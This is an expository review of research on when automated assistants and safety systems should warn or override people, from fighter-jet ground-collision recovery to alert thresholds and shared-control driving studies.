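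Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the system keeps predicting the path the jet would take if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up at five times normal gravity. It compares this path with the highest ground ahead plus a safety buffer. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tested the system, the recovery starts the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile.

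This resembles the calculation of V, but it uses one fixed manoeuvre instead of the maximum over all actions. Checking one manoeuvre is fast, but the system may step in while another escape, such as a turn, is still available. This matters little for a fighter, which climbs steeply. A slow transport aircraft might have to start climbing miles before a mountain that it could turn away from much later. Suplisson therefore calculates sideways escapes for heavy aircraft. In the FAA project's designs for slower aircraft, the system chooses between at least three manoeuvres: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. Each extra escape can move the deadline later, so the pilot can stay in control for longer.

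Test pilots helped to decide how late an automatic recovery should start. In flights in 1997, they triggered the recovery themselves at lower and lower altitudes, as long as they felt comfortable, and rated their anxiety after each one. Suplisson reports the results in seconds of "Time Available", which reaches zero when the planned recovery can no longer clear the ground. Pilots could see a recovery that started with more than 1.5 seconds available as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would still have been about to pull up.

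Burns said the finished system acts with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left. A pilot who reacted as slowly as the driver in the braking example would have no time to spare even if warned at the 1.5-second line. Warnings early enough to work would therefore have annoyed pilots, while a computer could wait past that line and still recover the jet.

The pilot keeps some control during the recovery. Converging arrows on the display and a sound signal that it is happening. The pilot can end it at any time or pull harder. The first pilot the system saved pulled seven times normal gravity and recovered higher above the ground than the automatic manoeuvre would have.

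*Auto GCAS*, an account by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with 12 saves, involving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. One of the pilots was a student who passed out during training and came round as the jet was recovering. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported that in December 2026 the head of the company's Israeli division gave the same figures as minimums and announced that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s. An earlier count by the US Air Force's Air Combat Command was four. Counting a save means judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, which is harder when the pilot was already pulling up than when they were unconscious.

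The evidence on unwanted activations is weaker. Air Combat Command reports that testing produced 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, and Suplisson describes the tested system as free of nuisance activations. But the test pilots were flying at the ground on purpose, so the number of recoveries mostly shows that the manoeuvre works. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki expect some nuisance activations in military use because of the technology's limits and the demands of combat flying, but they don't estimate how many (*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, 2024).

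### Why the last moment is unsafe to rely on

The 25-metre deadline is correct only if the car and the road behave as the calculation assumes. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 40 metres to stop. The car would then go over the edge at 44 km/h if the observer started braking at 25 metres.

Broad and colleagues allow for such errors by adding random noise to their predictions of how the machine will move. *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter safe set. It contains only states from which some input keeps the system inside the set under any disturbance within known limits. For a car whose braking varies between 5 and 8 m/s², this would mean planning for 5 and stepping in at 40 metres, even on dry days when 25 would be enough. If ice reduced braking to 2 m/s²,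 the guarantee would no longer hold.

Delay has a similar effect. If sensing, computing and applying the brakes take half a second in total, the car covers 10 of its 25 metres before it starts to slow. Even on a dry road, it reaches the edge at 46 km/h. A designer can include a known delay in the calculation, but an occasional long one is harder to allow for.

Drivers' reactions are harder to predict than a car's braking. A warning at 55 metres works for a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds, but a driver who takes 2.5 seconds has only 5 metres left to brake and goes over the edge at 64 km/h. Automatic braking does not depend on the driver's reaction time, but Oh and colleagues, who tested filters on drivers in a racing simulator, warn that abrupt overrides can surprise and confuse people.

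The observer also has to make assumptions about other people on the road. Oh and colleagues note that early systems for robots working near people guarded against the worst decisions those people could make, which can make a robot far too cautious. An observer that assumed any oncoming driver might swerve at any moment could hardly let its own driver use a two-lane road. If it assumes that oncoming drivers will stay in their lanes, its safe set includes states that are safe only as long as those drivers do.

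Finally, the work of an exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of variables, so designers have to approximate. The table above used only speed and distance, which would give 10,000 states to evaluate if each had 100 possible values. A more realistic car might need six variables, including its position across the road and its direction, which would give a trillion states. Adding a second car with six variables of its own would give a trillion trillion.

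Broad and colleagues simulate more than 10,000 possible inputs at every step, which for a simulated racing car means 60 times a second. They discard the inputs that lead to an unsafe state within a limited time, and pass on the remaining input closest to the user's own. This is fast enough for live use, but it can miss a crash that becomes unavoidable within that time and happens just afterwards. Chaubey and colleagues calculate their safe set in advance, so each live decision has to look only one step ahead. Their method requires a linear model of how the system moves. Oh and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the value, which works with many more variables but does not by itself guarantee that the estimates are right.

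A last-resort filter is especially sensitive to errors in those estimates. If the true value is 30 and the network estimates 28, the error is harmless because the filter has no reason to step in. But if the true value is −1 and the network estimates 1, an error of the same size keeps the filter from stepping in, and the car crashes.

The usual protection is to step in slightly before zero, as Auto GCAS does with its terrain buffer and its last fraction of a second. For the car at 20 m/s, braking from 40 metres instead of 25 covers either the wet road or the half-second delay, but not both. The driver loses only three-quarters of a second of undisturbed driving. But the system also overrides a driver on a dry road who was about to brake at 35 metres and would have stopped in time.

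## Speaking now or waiting

An observer that knows its deadline for speaking must still decide whether to speak sooner, while it is unsure that the user needs help. If there is a 40% chance that a driver is heading for the closed bridge, alerts in such cases will help four drivers in ten and needlessly disturb the other six.

### The threshold for acting

The usual way to weigh these against each other comes from Horvitz's 1999 paper on offering unrequested help, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. It distinguishes four outcomes, depending on whether the system acts and whether the user needs the help. Each outcome gets a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. The values here are only an illustration.

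| | User needs help | User does not need help |
|---|---|---|
| Observer acts | 1 | 0.6 |
| Observer stays silent | 0 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the user needs help. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

acting = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.6 = 0.6 + 0.4p

silence = p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

The two are equal when 1.4p = 0.4, which gives a threshold, p*, of 0.29. The observer should act above this threshold and stay silent below it, so at 40% the driver gets the alert.

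Now suppose the driver is in the middle of a busy junction, where a needless alert is more of a nuisance. If its utility drops from 0.6 to 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.44 and the same driver gets no alert. In general:

p* = c / (c + b)

Here c is what the user loses when the observer acts needlessly, and b is what the user gains when the observer gives needed help. If b is 100 times c, as it might be for a collapsed bridge, the threshold is about 1%. Alerts can then be justified even if most are false alarms, as long as the user does not start to ignore them.

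Horvitz tried the idea in LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to check the calendar or make an appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct. If it couldn't work out the day, it showed the whole week, since a rough answer is more useful than a precise one that the user has to undo. Users could change the utilities or set the thresholds directly.

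The threshold works only if the probabilities are about right. LookOut's classifier first learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them about scheduling. In an inbox where one message in twenty is about a meeting, it will tend to overestimate these probabilities unless someone corrects for the difference. Horvitz gives no figures on how often users welcomed LookOut's offers.

### Asking first

Asking the user is a third option, with its own utilities. Suppose asking has a utility of 0.8 when the user needs help, because the help comes a little later, and 0.9 when they don't, because saying no takes a moment. With the values in the table, silence is best when p is below 0.11, asking is best from 0.11 to 0.60, and acting is best above that. An observer that can ask should therefore speak up at a lower probability than one that can't, but should need a higher probability to act without asking.

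Asking takes time, though. Three seconds from the bridge, the driver would answer too late, so asking a driver who needs help is worth 0. With the other values unchanged, asking is never the best choice, however likely the driver is to need help.

A question can be pointless even when there is plenty of time to ask it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a review, points out that the answer to a question has value only if it could change what the system does next. Asking a driver "Would you like to hear about a road closure?" interrupts them about as much as telling them the road is closed.

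### What an interruption costs

An interruption can be more disruptive at one minute than at the next. Horvitz studied LookOut's users and found that they wanted to finish reading a message before looking at the calendar, and that longer messages took them longer. LookOut therefore delayed its offer according to the length of the message, and it could learn an individual user's pace.

In later work on a system called the Notification Platform, Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, in *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication*, compared an alert now with what would happen if the system kept quiet. The user may well see the information later anyway, so the value of an alert is only the difference:

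net value = value of the information now − its value when the user would otherwise see it − cost of the disruption

Suppose a driver is on a difficult roundabout, where news of the closure is worth 10 but the distraction of an alert takes away 3. In two minutes the driver will stop at a level crossing and look at the map. If there is still a turn-off after the crossing, the news will be worth 9 there, so the net value of an alert now is 10 − 9 − 3 = −2 and the app should wait. If the last turn-off comes before the crossing, the news will be worth nothing by then, and the net value of an alert now is 10 − 0 − 3 = 7.

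The Notification Platform estimated the user's attention from a microphone, a camera, the calendar and computer activity, then assigned a dollar value to each alert. In one example, it estimated that the user was alone and concentrating hard, and only two instant messages were worth the disruption. Horvitz and colleagues also describe *bounded deferral*, in which a device holds a message until a good moment, but delivers it before a deadline even if no such moment comes. For the closed bridge, the deadline would have to leave enough time to reach the last turn-off.

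*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) applies the same reasoning to programming assistants. It suggests estimating how disruptive an interruption would be from signs such as idle time, editing speed, test runs and a recently dismissed offer.

Help that a person needs may still be unwelcome, and people also accept help that they did not need. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, therefore estimate two probabilities, that the user needs help and that the user would accept it. Their system offers help when

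P(accept) ≥ C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + P(need) × C(miss))

where each C is the cost of that kind of error. If a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm, a user who has a 90% chance of needing help gets an offer when the chance of acceptance is at least 27%. At a 20% chance of needing help, the chance of acceptance has to be at least 62.5%.

Fu and colleagues tested this on 233 recorded sequences of people writing, coding and going about daily life. A panel of three AI models decided which offers were right, and agreed with human judges in 89% of a sample. About 23% of the system's offers were unwanted, compared with 50% for an earlier system trained for the same benchmark. When the researchers left out the probability of need and used acceptance alone, the share of unwanted offers rose to 62.5%. They attributed the rise to people accepting useful suggestions that come at a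 bad time.

The adjustable threshold did not always help. On the underlying model, before it was trained to give realistic probabilities, a plain threshold of 0.5 gave an F-score of 80.74%, while the adjustable one gave 70.29%. A more refined rule can make results worse if it relies on poor estimates.

Using acceptance as the test is also risky when the danger is serious. A driver who dismisses most alerts would have a low P(accept), so might not be warned about a collapsed bridge. Fu and colleagues say that critical security warnings need a hard rule that the cost calculation can't override. They also treat the two costs as constant, although they acknowledge that the cost of a miss rises as a deadline approaches.

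### The oil behind the one-way door

In *HELP! Providing Proactive Support in the Presence of Knowledge Asymmetry*, Caglar and Sreedharan (2024) use a kitchen to show why this matters. A wall divides the kitchen into left and right sides, each with an oven. A person on the left wants to switch on either oven. The door between the two sides opens only from the left. Oil has just spilled on the right, blocking the way to that oven. The observer's sensors have detected the spill, but the person doesn't know about it.

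If the observer waits to speak until failure is more likely than success, the point of no return for the goal may already have passed. In the example, failure becomes more likely only after the fourth step, when the person has gone through the door. A warning then can prevent a fall, but the person can't reach the right oven because of the oil or return to the left one.

A lower threshold would make the warning come earlier, but using it everywhere would also cause false alarms for people who had barely set out and were going to the left oven. The observer needs a threshold that drops when the person reaches the door.

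In Horvitz's terms, the utility of staying silent when the user needs help can change from one step to the next. Silence does little harm two steps from the door, because the observer can still speak at the next step, but at the door it may make the user miss the goal. Horvitz allowed for utilities that change with the situation, but someone still has to calculate them.

### Working out what the user doesn't know

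Caglar and Sreedharan's method starts with two models of the task, one of what the user believes and one of what the observer knows. Each model lists the starting facts, the possible actions, what each action requires and changes, and the goal. In the kitchen, the only relevant difference is the oil, so the user's model allows plans that reach the right oven but the observer's does not.

The observer next estimates P(fail), the probability that the user is following a plan that works in the user's model but not in the observer's. There are usually too many plans to list, so the method merges the two models into one. The merged model keeps two copies of every fact, one for what the user believes and one for what is true, and adds a marker that switches on as soon as the user takes an action that would not work. The observer can then use plan recognition to compare the goal of reaching the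 oven with the marker on to the goal of reaching it with the marker off.

This avoids the problem with the hidden pit on the grid, because both alternatives end at the user's goal and the only question is whether the route works. The method assumes that people prefer short plans but don't always choose the shortest, and that a plan with one more step is about 37% as likely to be chosen. If only the ten shortest routes on that grid are counted, six of which go through the pit, P(fail) would be 0.6 before the user had moved.

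In practice, Caglar and Sreedharan use Ramírez and Geffner's method for comparing plans. On the same grid, it would give 0.5 if the two kinds of plan started out equally likely, because the shortest plan of each kind is five moves long. Comparing only these two plans saves a lot of computation but leaves out the number of ways to fail.

The observer then has to decide what to say. The method searches for the smallest set of facts that would leave the user with no failing plan. It leaves out differences between the two models that have no bearing on the task, such as a change in the weather outside the kitchen. In the kitchen, the set contains only the location of the oil.

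The set of facts the observer has to mention can shrink as the user goes on, but it never grows. Suppose a user doesn't know about broken glass on one route and oil on another. At the start, the observer has to mention both. Once the user has gone down one route and can't turn back, one fact is enough. Waiting can therefore shorten the message, but it also reduces the user's options for recovering. In tests on three planning problems, the message became shorter over time in two and stayed the same length in the third.

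"No failing plan" is a strict requirement. The user's model assigns a small probability even to a very long detour, so the observer has to mention a hazard there too. A message that removed nearly all the risk might be much shorter.

### When waiting costs more than speaking

The final step is the decision to speak. An exact solution would have to take account of every plan the user might be following and everything the observer might learn later, which is rarely practical. Caglar and Sreedharan look only one step ahead:

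cost of waiting = P(fail) × the expected cost of the next state

If the next state is a failure, it carries the penalty for failure. Otherwise it carries the penalty for speaking, as if the observer would speak then. A failure is any state from which the user can no longer reach the goal, so being trapped on the right side of the kitchen counts even if nobody slips. The observer speaks when the penalty for waiting is greater than the penalty for speaking now.

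Suppose P(fail) is 0.4, and a user on a failing plan has a 0.5 chance of going through the door at the next step. Speaking costs 1. If failure costs 10:

cost of waiting = 0.4 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1) = 2.2

This is more than 1, so the observer speaks, although the user will probably be fine. If failure costs only 2:

cost of waiting = 0.4 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.6

Now the observer waits. The same formula gives the lowest P(fail) at which the observer would speak in other situations.

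| Chance of passing the door next, if the plan is a failing one | Failure costs 2 | Failure costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never speaks | Never speaks |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The threshold for speaking drops as the user approaches the door, as it should in the kitchen example. When the user can't pass the door at the next step, the observer stays silent, however likely failure is, because speaking one step later would be no worse. This leaves the user free from interference until waiting carries a risk.

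Caglar and Sreedharan argue that this rule is cautious, meaning it never makes the observer speak later than the best possible policy would. The argument does not seem to hold in general. It assumes that waiting has no downside when the user's plan is sound, but the observer can't tell which users have sound plans, so it may have to speak to them at the next step anyway.

For example, suppose that P(fail) is 0.5, failure costs 10 and speaking costs 1. A user on a failing plan has a 0.1 chance of going through the door now, and will otherwise certainly go through at the next step. The rule gives 0.5 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.95, which is less than 1, so the observer waits. But the expected cost of waiting is 0.5 for the risk that the user goes through now, plus 0.95 for speaking at the next step if they have not, assuming the observer learns nothing more in between. The total is 1.45, so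 speaking now would have been better.

### The tests, and a result that does not fit

Caglar and Sreedharan compared this pre-emptive rule with the simple policy of speaking once failure is more likely than success. They used four standard planning problems, Elevator, Rovers, Gripper and Zenotravel. To simulate a user with false beliefs, they randomly deleted five conditions or effects from the correct model. They combined five such models with five versions of each problem, for 25 cases per problem. The table shows averages for the more exact of two planners.

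| Problem | Step at which the user would fail | Simple policy speaks at step | Simple policy too late | Pre-emptive rule speaks at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator | 4.04 | 3.2 | 3.6 of 5 | 0.95 |
| Rovers | 7.04 | 6.9 | 4.8 of 5 | 2.9 |
| Gripper | 3.44 | 3.2 | 4.8 of 5 | 1.2 |
| Zenotravel | 4.16 | 3.5 | 4.2 of 5 | 0.5 |

The pre-emptive rule was never too late, even with a faster but less exact planner. With that planner, the simple policy was too late in 2.4 to 4.4 cases out of 5.

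These results seem inconsistent with the rule as published. In the tests, the penalty for failure was twice the penalty for speaking. If the penalty for speaking is 1, the penalty for waiting is at most 2 × P(fail), which exceeds 1 only when P(fail) is above 0.5. Under the simple policy, the system also speaks when P(fail) passes 0.5. Under the pre-emptive rule, it should therefore speak at the same time or later, but in the table it speaks two to four steps earlier.

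The tests may have used a higher cost of failure, or the program may have calculated something other than the printed formula. Elsewhere, Caglar and Sreedharan say that failure should cost far more than speaking, and with a cost of 10 the rule could easily have the system speak first. Caglar's doctoral dissertation, *Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems* (2025), repeats the formula, the cost setting and the table without explaining the mismatch. The results still show that speaking early prevents failures that the simple policy misses, but not how well the published rule works at that cost setting.

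Speaking early is also easy in these tests because the results cover only users who were heading for failure, and so include no false alarms. An observer that always spoke before the first step would never have been late either, and the pre-emptive rule came close to doing this in Zenotravel. A fairer test would include users with sound plans and count how many the observer interrupted.

The experiments involved no people, so they did not measure the burden on users. The calculations were also far too slow to warn someone crossing a kitchen before they reached the oil. With the more exact planner, the pre-emptive rule took between 77 seconds and 30 minutes on average, depending on the problem. With the faster planner, it took between 73 seconds and 15 minutes. Finding the smallest set of facts took a further 279 seconds on average.

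### What later work adds

The pre-emptive rule assumes that a message corrects the user's beliefs permanently, so the observer never needs to repeat it. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In its experiment, an assistant gave people alerts during a time-critical task, taking into account what they had already been told in a briefing. The benefit appeared in people's immediate clicks but not in their answers about the situation after the scene had ended. They may have forgotten, or the questions may not have brought out what they still knew. If they had forgotten, a user warned well before reaching the door might also forget the warning by the time they got there.

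That experiment, like the kitchen example, also gave the assistant accurate information about what the user knew. A real observer has to infer this. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026), a robot estimates where a person thinks objects are and picks out those that are far from there. A language model then chooses which of these matter for the person's current activity. This should be much quicker than searching for the smallest set of facts, but the language model could leave out the one that matters.

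*MindHelper* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach to timing. Its robot says nothing about a false belief until the belief stops the person from making progress. In one example, David looks for an apple in the wrong place, and the robot fetches it from the refrigerator only after he fails to find it. David loses a few moments and gets no unnecessary advice. This policy makes sense when the person can recover from every mistake. In the kitchen with the one-way door, the belief wouldn't block the person's progress until they were trapped.

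A model can also compare speaking with silence by predicting the result of each. Zhang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *See, Foresee, Act*, built an assistant for shops that watches a customer on video and can greet them, ask a question, give information, recommend a product or hold back. It predicts what each choice would lead to before picking one. Its choice matched the reference answer in 63.65% of 509 test cases. When the researchers removed only the prediction for holding back, but left holding back as an option, the figure fell to 47.94%.

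A system may therefore undervalue silence if its input does not describe what silence would achieve. However, the general-purpose models Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o scored about 69% to 70% on the same cases, so the predictions may mainly have compensated for weaknesses in a small model. Rules and expert review determined the reference answers, so the test does not show whether real customers would have been better off. *Proactive Service Agents* finds the same gap across the field, where most evidence comes from constructed examples, recordings and short simulations. It calls for measuring how much better or worse people do with an intervention than with silence.

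In *Proactive Decision Support using Automated Planning* (2016), people used a system that raised alerts while they were drawing up a plan. Most preferred being alerted in advance to having to replan after the plan failed. They disagreed about whether the system should stop them or let them continue despite a warning. An alert may be less of a nuisance during planning, because people then expect to think about what could go wrong.

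People carrying out a task seem more divided. *RegulAR* (2026), a study of an augmented-reality assistant for step-by-step tasks, found that some users valued continuous support, while others wanted more control and less intervention. In its preliminary study, participants kept asking questions such as "Can I move on?", so they partly wanted confirmation that nothing was wrong. An observer that speaks only when it expects a failure would never give them that confirmation. Caglar plans to study whether people prefer help at the start of a task or just before failure becomes inevitable or costly, and how they react to longer messages that include irrelevant facts.

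One experiment gives a measure of how much needless information people will tolerate. In *Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), 20 people played a cooking game with instructions withheld, such as how to open a locked door. The researchers' system, SENSEI, watched each person's first attempt, inferred which facts the player was missing and explained them before the second. It found and corrected 89.5% of the gaps in players' knowledge, but only 55.5% of its corrections were both necessary and right.

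On average, each person received 1.90 tips that were new to them and 1.64 that they already knew. They still rated the system's helpfulness at 4.27 out of 5. After the tips, the overlap between their steps and an expert's rose from 0.736 to 0.844, though some of this gain may come from practice, since no one made a second attempt without tips. The tips also came between attempts, and people might be less patient with a needless tip that interrupts them, for example while they are carrying a hot pan.

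## Correcting a person's actions and the sense of control

Besides alerting a driver, a system can change what the driver is already doing, for example by adding some brake or turning the wheel a little further. Engineers call this *shared control* or *shared autonomy*. The user gives a command, the system computes another, and the machine carries out a combination of the two. This can work in the last second, when an alert would come too late for the driver to act on it, but the user's movements no longer fully determine what the machine does.

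### Mixing two commands

The simplest combination is a weighted average:

command carried out = α × system's command + (1 − α) × user's command

The user has full control when α is 0, and the system decides the direction when α is 1. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, tested this with 24 people who used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards objects. The system always steered straight for the object. In one part of the study, the researchers varied α without telling participants its value. Higher values improved performance, measured by the length of the arm's path, but lowered participants' sense of control.

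The system knew the goal in this task, so its corrections were nearly always useful, but people still felt less in control. Collier and colleagues also cite a three-week trial in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm either manually or fully automatically. The automatic arm took much less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with the manual one.

A fixed α also interferes constantly, even when the user is doing nothing wrong. The last-resort filter errs in the opposite direction, doing nothing until the safety value reaches zero and then completely overriding the driver's input.

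### The smallest safe correction

Oh and colleagues designed a *human-centred safety filter* to avoid both faults. At every step, it looks for the action u closest to the driver's own that satisfies

Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x)

V(x) is the safety value, the smallest margin the car can still keep, and Q(x, u) is the same value if the driver takes action u first. The designer chooses γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. If the driver's action passes the test, the filter does not change it.

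The rule limits how much safety the driver can use up in one step. If γ is 0.9, one step may lower V by at most 10%, for example from 100 to 90 or from 10 to 9. The permitted drop therefore shrinks as the danger gets closer.

This also determines when the filter starts to act. If the driver's chosen action would lower the value V by 3 at every step, the filter steps in when V − 3 is less than γV, that is, when V is below 3 / (1 − γ). The simulator in the study ran 30 steps a second.

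| γ | Lowest value allowed one step after V = 10 | Correction starts when V is below | Time left before V would reach zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.03 s |
| 0.7 | 7 | 10 | 0.11 s |
| 0.9 | 9 | 30 | 0.33 s |

A higher γ therefore makes the system intervene earlier, though in this example even the earliest intervention comes only a third of a second before the last-resort filter would take over.

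In practice, the filter tries only 2,000 points on a straight line between the driver's action and the safest action the system knows, and takes the one nearest the driver's that passes. This is the weighted average again, except that the system chooses α afresh at every step and keeps it as low as safety allows. Steering, throttle and brake therefore all move together. If the safest action also turns the wheel, going halfway towards it to get more braking turns the wheel halfway too. Oh and colleagues had tried searching more widely, but the results were less safe because the neural network that estimates Q makes errors.

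### Eighty-three drivers in a racing simulator

To test the filter on people, Oh and colleagues had 83 volunteers race against one computer-driven car on a simulated Silverstone circuit, using a steering wheel and pedals. In the assisted session, 29 people had the human-centred filter with γ set to 0.7, 29 had the last-resort filter, and 25 had no filter. The three groups had similar driving experience.

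Each person drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes with their group's filter, if it had one, then another five without help. Before the middle session, the researchers told everyone, including the group with no filter, that they might get AI assistance, so that any effect of expecting help would be present in all three groups. Both filters used the same neural network to judge danger, and arrows on the screen showed the driver the direction and size of each correction.

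The human-centred filter corrected the driver more often than the last-resort filter, but by smaller amounts. It changed the driver's input for 30.3% of the session, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter. The average change was 0.184 with the human-centred filter and 0.305 with the last-resort filter, on a scale where steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1. These averages seem to include moments when the filter made no correction. If so, a typical correction was about 0.6 with the human-centred filter and 1.5 with the last-resort one. If the averages cover only the corrections, the two filters changed the driver's input by almost the same total amount, with the human-centred filter's changes spread over more of the session.

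After each session, people rated statements such as "I felt I was in control of the vehicle throughout the race" on a five-point scale. The table compares the groups in the assisted session. "Significant" means chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large.

| Measure | Human-centred filter compared with last-resort filter | Human-centred filter compared with no filter |
|---|---|---|
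| Feeling of control | Significantly higher | Lower on average, not significant |
| Smoothness of the drive | Significantly higher | Lower on average, not significant |
| Overall satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |
| Leaving the track | Less often, not significant | Significantly less often |
| Collisions | Fewer, not significant | Fewer, not significant |

The study used ratings of smoothness to measure comfort, because people can hardly judge the comfort of a ride in a rig that doesn't move. Drivers without a filter felt most in control but were less satisfied than those with the human-centred filter, so people will apparently give up a little control to stay on the track. With the last-resort filter, ratings of control and smoothness were lower in the second session than in the first.

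Oh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the unclear result on collisions. They had not trained the network to expect a rival that swerves into the driver on purpose, because a filter that expected this would never allow overtaking. Some unassisted drivers also overtook so fast that they left the track, which counted as a different kind of failure.

The last session gave a hint of over-reliance on the filters. While help was available, only the group with the human-centred filter averaged under three minutes a lap. When the help was removed, both filter groups slowed down and were slightly slower than the group that had never had help, which had kept improving. None of these differences in lap time was significant.

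### Acting earlier, or heeding the driver

The human-centred filter acts sooner than the last-resort one. It also starts from what the driver is doing, whereas the last-resort filter discards the driver's input. Either difference could explain these ratings, so they don't establish that people feel more in control when a system steps in earlier.

A fairer comparison would use a filter that waits as long as possible but then takes the driver's input into account. Setting γ to 0 comes close to this. Oh and colleagues compared ten values of γ, from 0 to 0.9, for ten minutes each, but with a computer program driving instead of a person. As γ rose and the filter acted earlier, the drive became smoother, but the filter changed the program's input more.

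If larger changes weaken the sense of control, acting earlier should have made the ratings of control worse, so the better ratings more likely came from heeding the driver. This evidence is only indirect, since a program has no sense of control and doesn't adapt to being corrected as a person might, but it suggests that comfort and control need different timing. The researchers first picked the setting of 0.7 as a compromise after trying the simulator themselves.

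Oh and colleagues also compare their filter with unassisted driving. They conclude that it "does not compromise human agency", because people's ratings of control did not differ significantly with and without the filter. But failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. With groups of 29 and 25 people, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The study could easily have missed a moderate loss in the sense of control, and the average rating was lower with the filter. To show that any loss is negligible, researchers would have to decide in advance the largest loss they would count as negligible, then test whether the data rule out a larger one.

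### Limiting the number of interventions

An older idea is to ration interventions. Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, trained assistants for two video games, one about landing a spacecraft and the other Super Mario Bros. They tried three ways of limiting how often the assistant overrode the player:

- **A budget.** The assistant gets a fixed number of interventions per game. When it has used them up, it has to accept whatever the player does.
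- **A fixed price.** Every intervention costs the assistant λ points during training, so it learns to step in only when it expects to gain more than that. At a price of 5, it would prevent a mistake that costs 20 points but not one that costs 3.
- **An adjusting price.** The player names an acceptable rate, such as 10% of all moves, and the training program sets the price. Each intervention raises λ by nine units and each move without one lowers it by one unit, so the price is stable when the assistant steps in on one move in ten.

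The fixed penalty for each intervention worked best. In Super Mario, it let the assistant come close to the best possible score while overriding 21% of moves. The budget did badly with a simulated player that reacted late, because that player's games lasted longer and the assistant ran out of interventions. The adjusting penalty was easy to set but did not reliably keep interventions within the limit. When the benefit of an intervention outweighed the penalty, the assistant still intervened, and Tan and colleagues concede that the method can't serve users who want very few interventions.

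All the players in these tests were programs, so the study measured scores and intervention rates but not anyone's sense of control. The number of interventions may be a poor substitute, because a slight turn of the wheel counts the same as a full takeover. In the racing study, the last-resort filter acted for less of the session, but people felt less in control with it.

A daily limit on interventions has a more serious flaw when the danger is real. If the system had already reached the limit by correcting a driver near kerbs and puddles, it could not intervene when the driver approached a collapsed bridge.

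McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) object in *Shared Autonomy with IDA* that a system should be penalised only for needless interventions, because intervening is not bad in itself. Their assistant doesn't know the user's goal, so for every goal the user might have, it estimates whether its own action or the user's would turn out better. It scores +1 if its own is better and −1 if the user's is. It steps in only if the average is 1, meaning its action is better for every possible goal.

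Suppose a driver could be heading for any of three places. If braking is better for two of them and worse for the third, the average is (1 + 1 − 1) / 3 = 0.33, and the system leaves the driver alone. If the road ahead has collapsed, braking is better for all three, so the average is 1 and the system brakes.

McMahan and colleagues tested this rule on eight people playing the spacecraft game. The players reported more autonomy with it, and preferred it both to playing alone and to an assistant that was always active. But the rule won't help a driver who is about to miss the turning for home, because driving on would be right for someone with a different destination. It also ignores how much better the system's action is than the user's, so the system could override a user for almost no gain.

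### Feeling more in control with less of it

Chaubey and colleagues tested their safety filter, which also makes the smallest correction it can, on 66 people. They used a joystick to steer a small simulated robot past obstacles to a series of goals. Everyone did the task with and without the filter, and half started with the filter. The robot had momentum, so it kept sliding after the user let go of the stick. More than three-quarters of the participants rarely used joysticks.

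With the filter, no one hit an obstacle. People found the task less demanding and finished it faster, even compared with only the collision-free unassisted runs. One participant said that without help they chose cautious routes and were always ready to stop, while with help they took shorter, more aggressive routes. As in the racing study, people showed a sign of reliance. Those who started with the filter took longer when they later worked without it.

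People agreed significantly more with the statement "The agent accurately followed my actions" when the filter was on. This is surprising because the filter was the only thing that ever made the robot depart from the user's commands. People were probably judging whether the robot did what they wanted, which was to miss the wall, rather than whether it followed their exact commands. Without the filter, a collision also sent the robot back to the last goal reached, which may have felt like a loss of control.

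This seems to contradict the robot-arm study, in which more help meant a weaker sense of control. But that system kept pulling towards the path it had chosen, while this one did not intervene in open space. In a separate test, Chaubey and colleagues had a user steer a real robot arm with a 19-millimetre peg through passages 32 millimetres wide. When the peg was well aligned, the filter passed on the user's commands unchanged. People may care less about how much help they get than about whether it overrules a choice that matters to them.

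### How to measure the sense of control

The most common way to measure the sense of control is to have people rate it. Ratings are easy to collect and measure the feeling directly, but people give them afterwards, and the wording of the question can change what they judge.

A second approach is to measure how far the machine departs from the user's command, as Oh and colleagues did with the size of the input changes. Collier and colleagues propose using the angle between the direction the user commanded and the direction the machine took. Suppose a user pushes the joystick straight ahead while the system's command points 60 degrees to the right. The arm moves 30 degrees to the right of the user's command with α at 0.5, and about 14 degrees with α at 0.25. If both commands point the same way, the angle is zero even when the system has full control.

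A machine can calculate this angle many times a second without asking the user anything, so it could give back some control when the angle gets too large. But the angle measures only disagreement, and the maze participants reported feeling more in control with a filter that sometimes disagreed with them.

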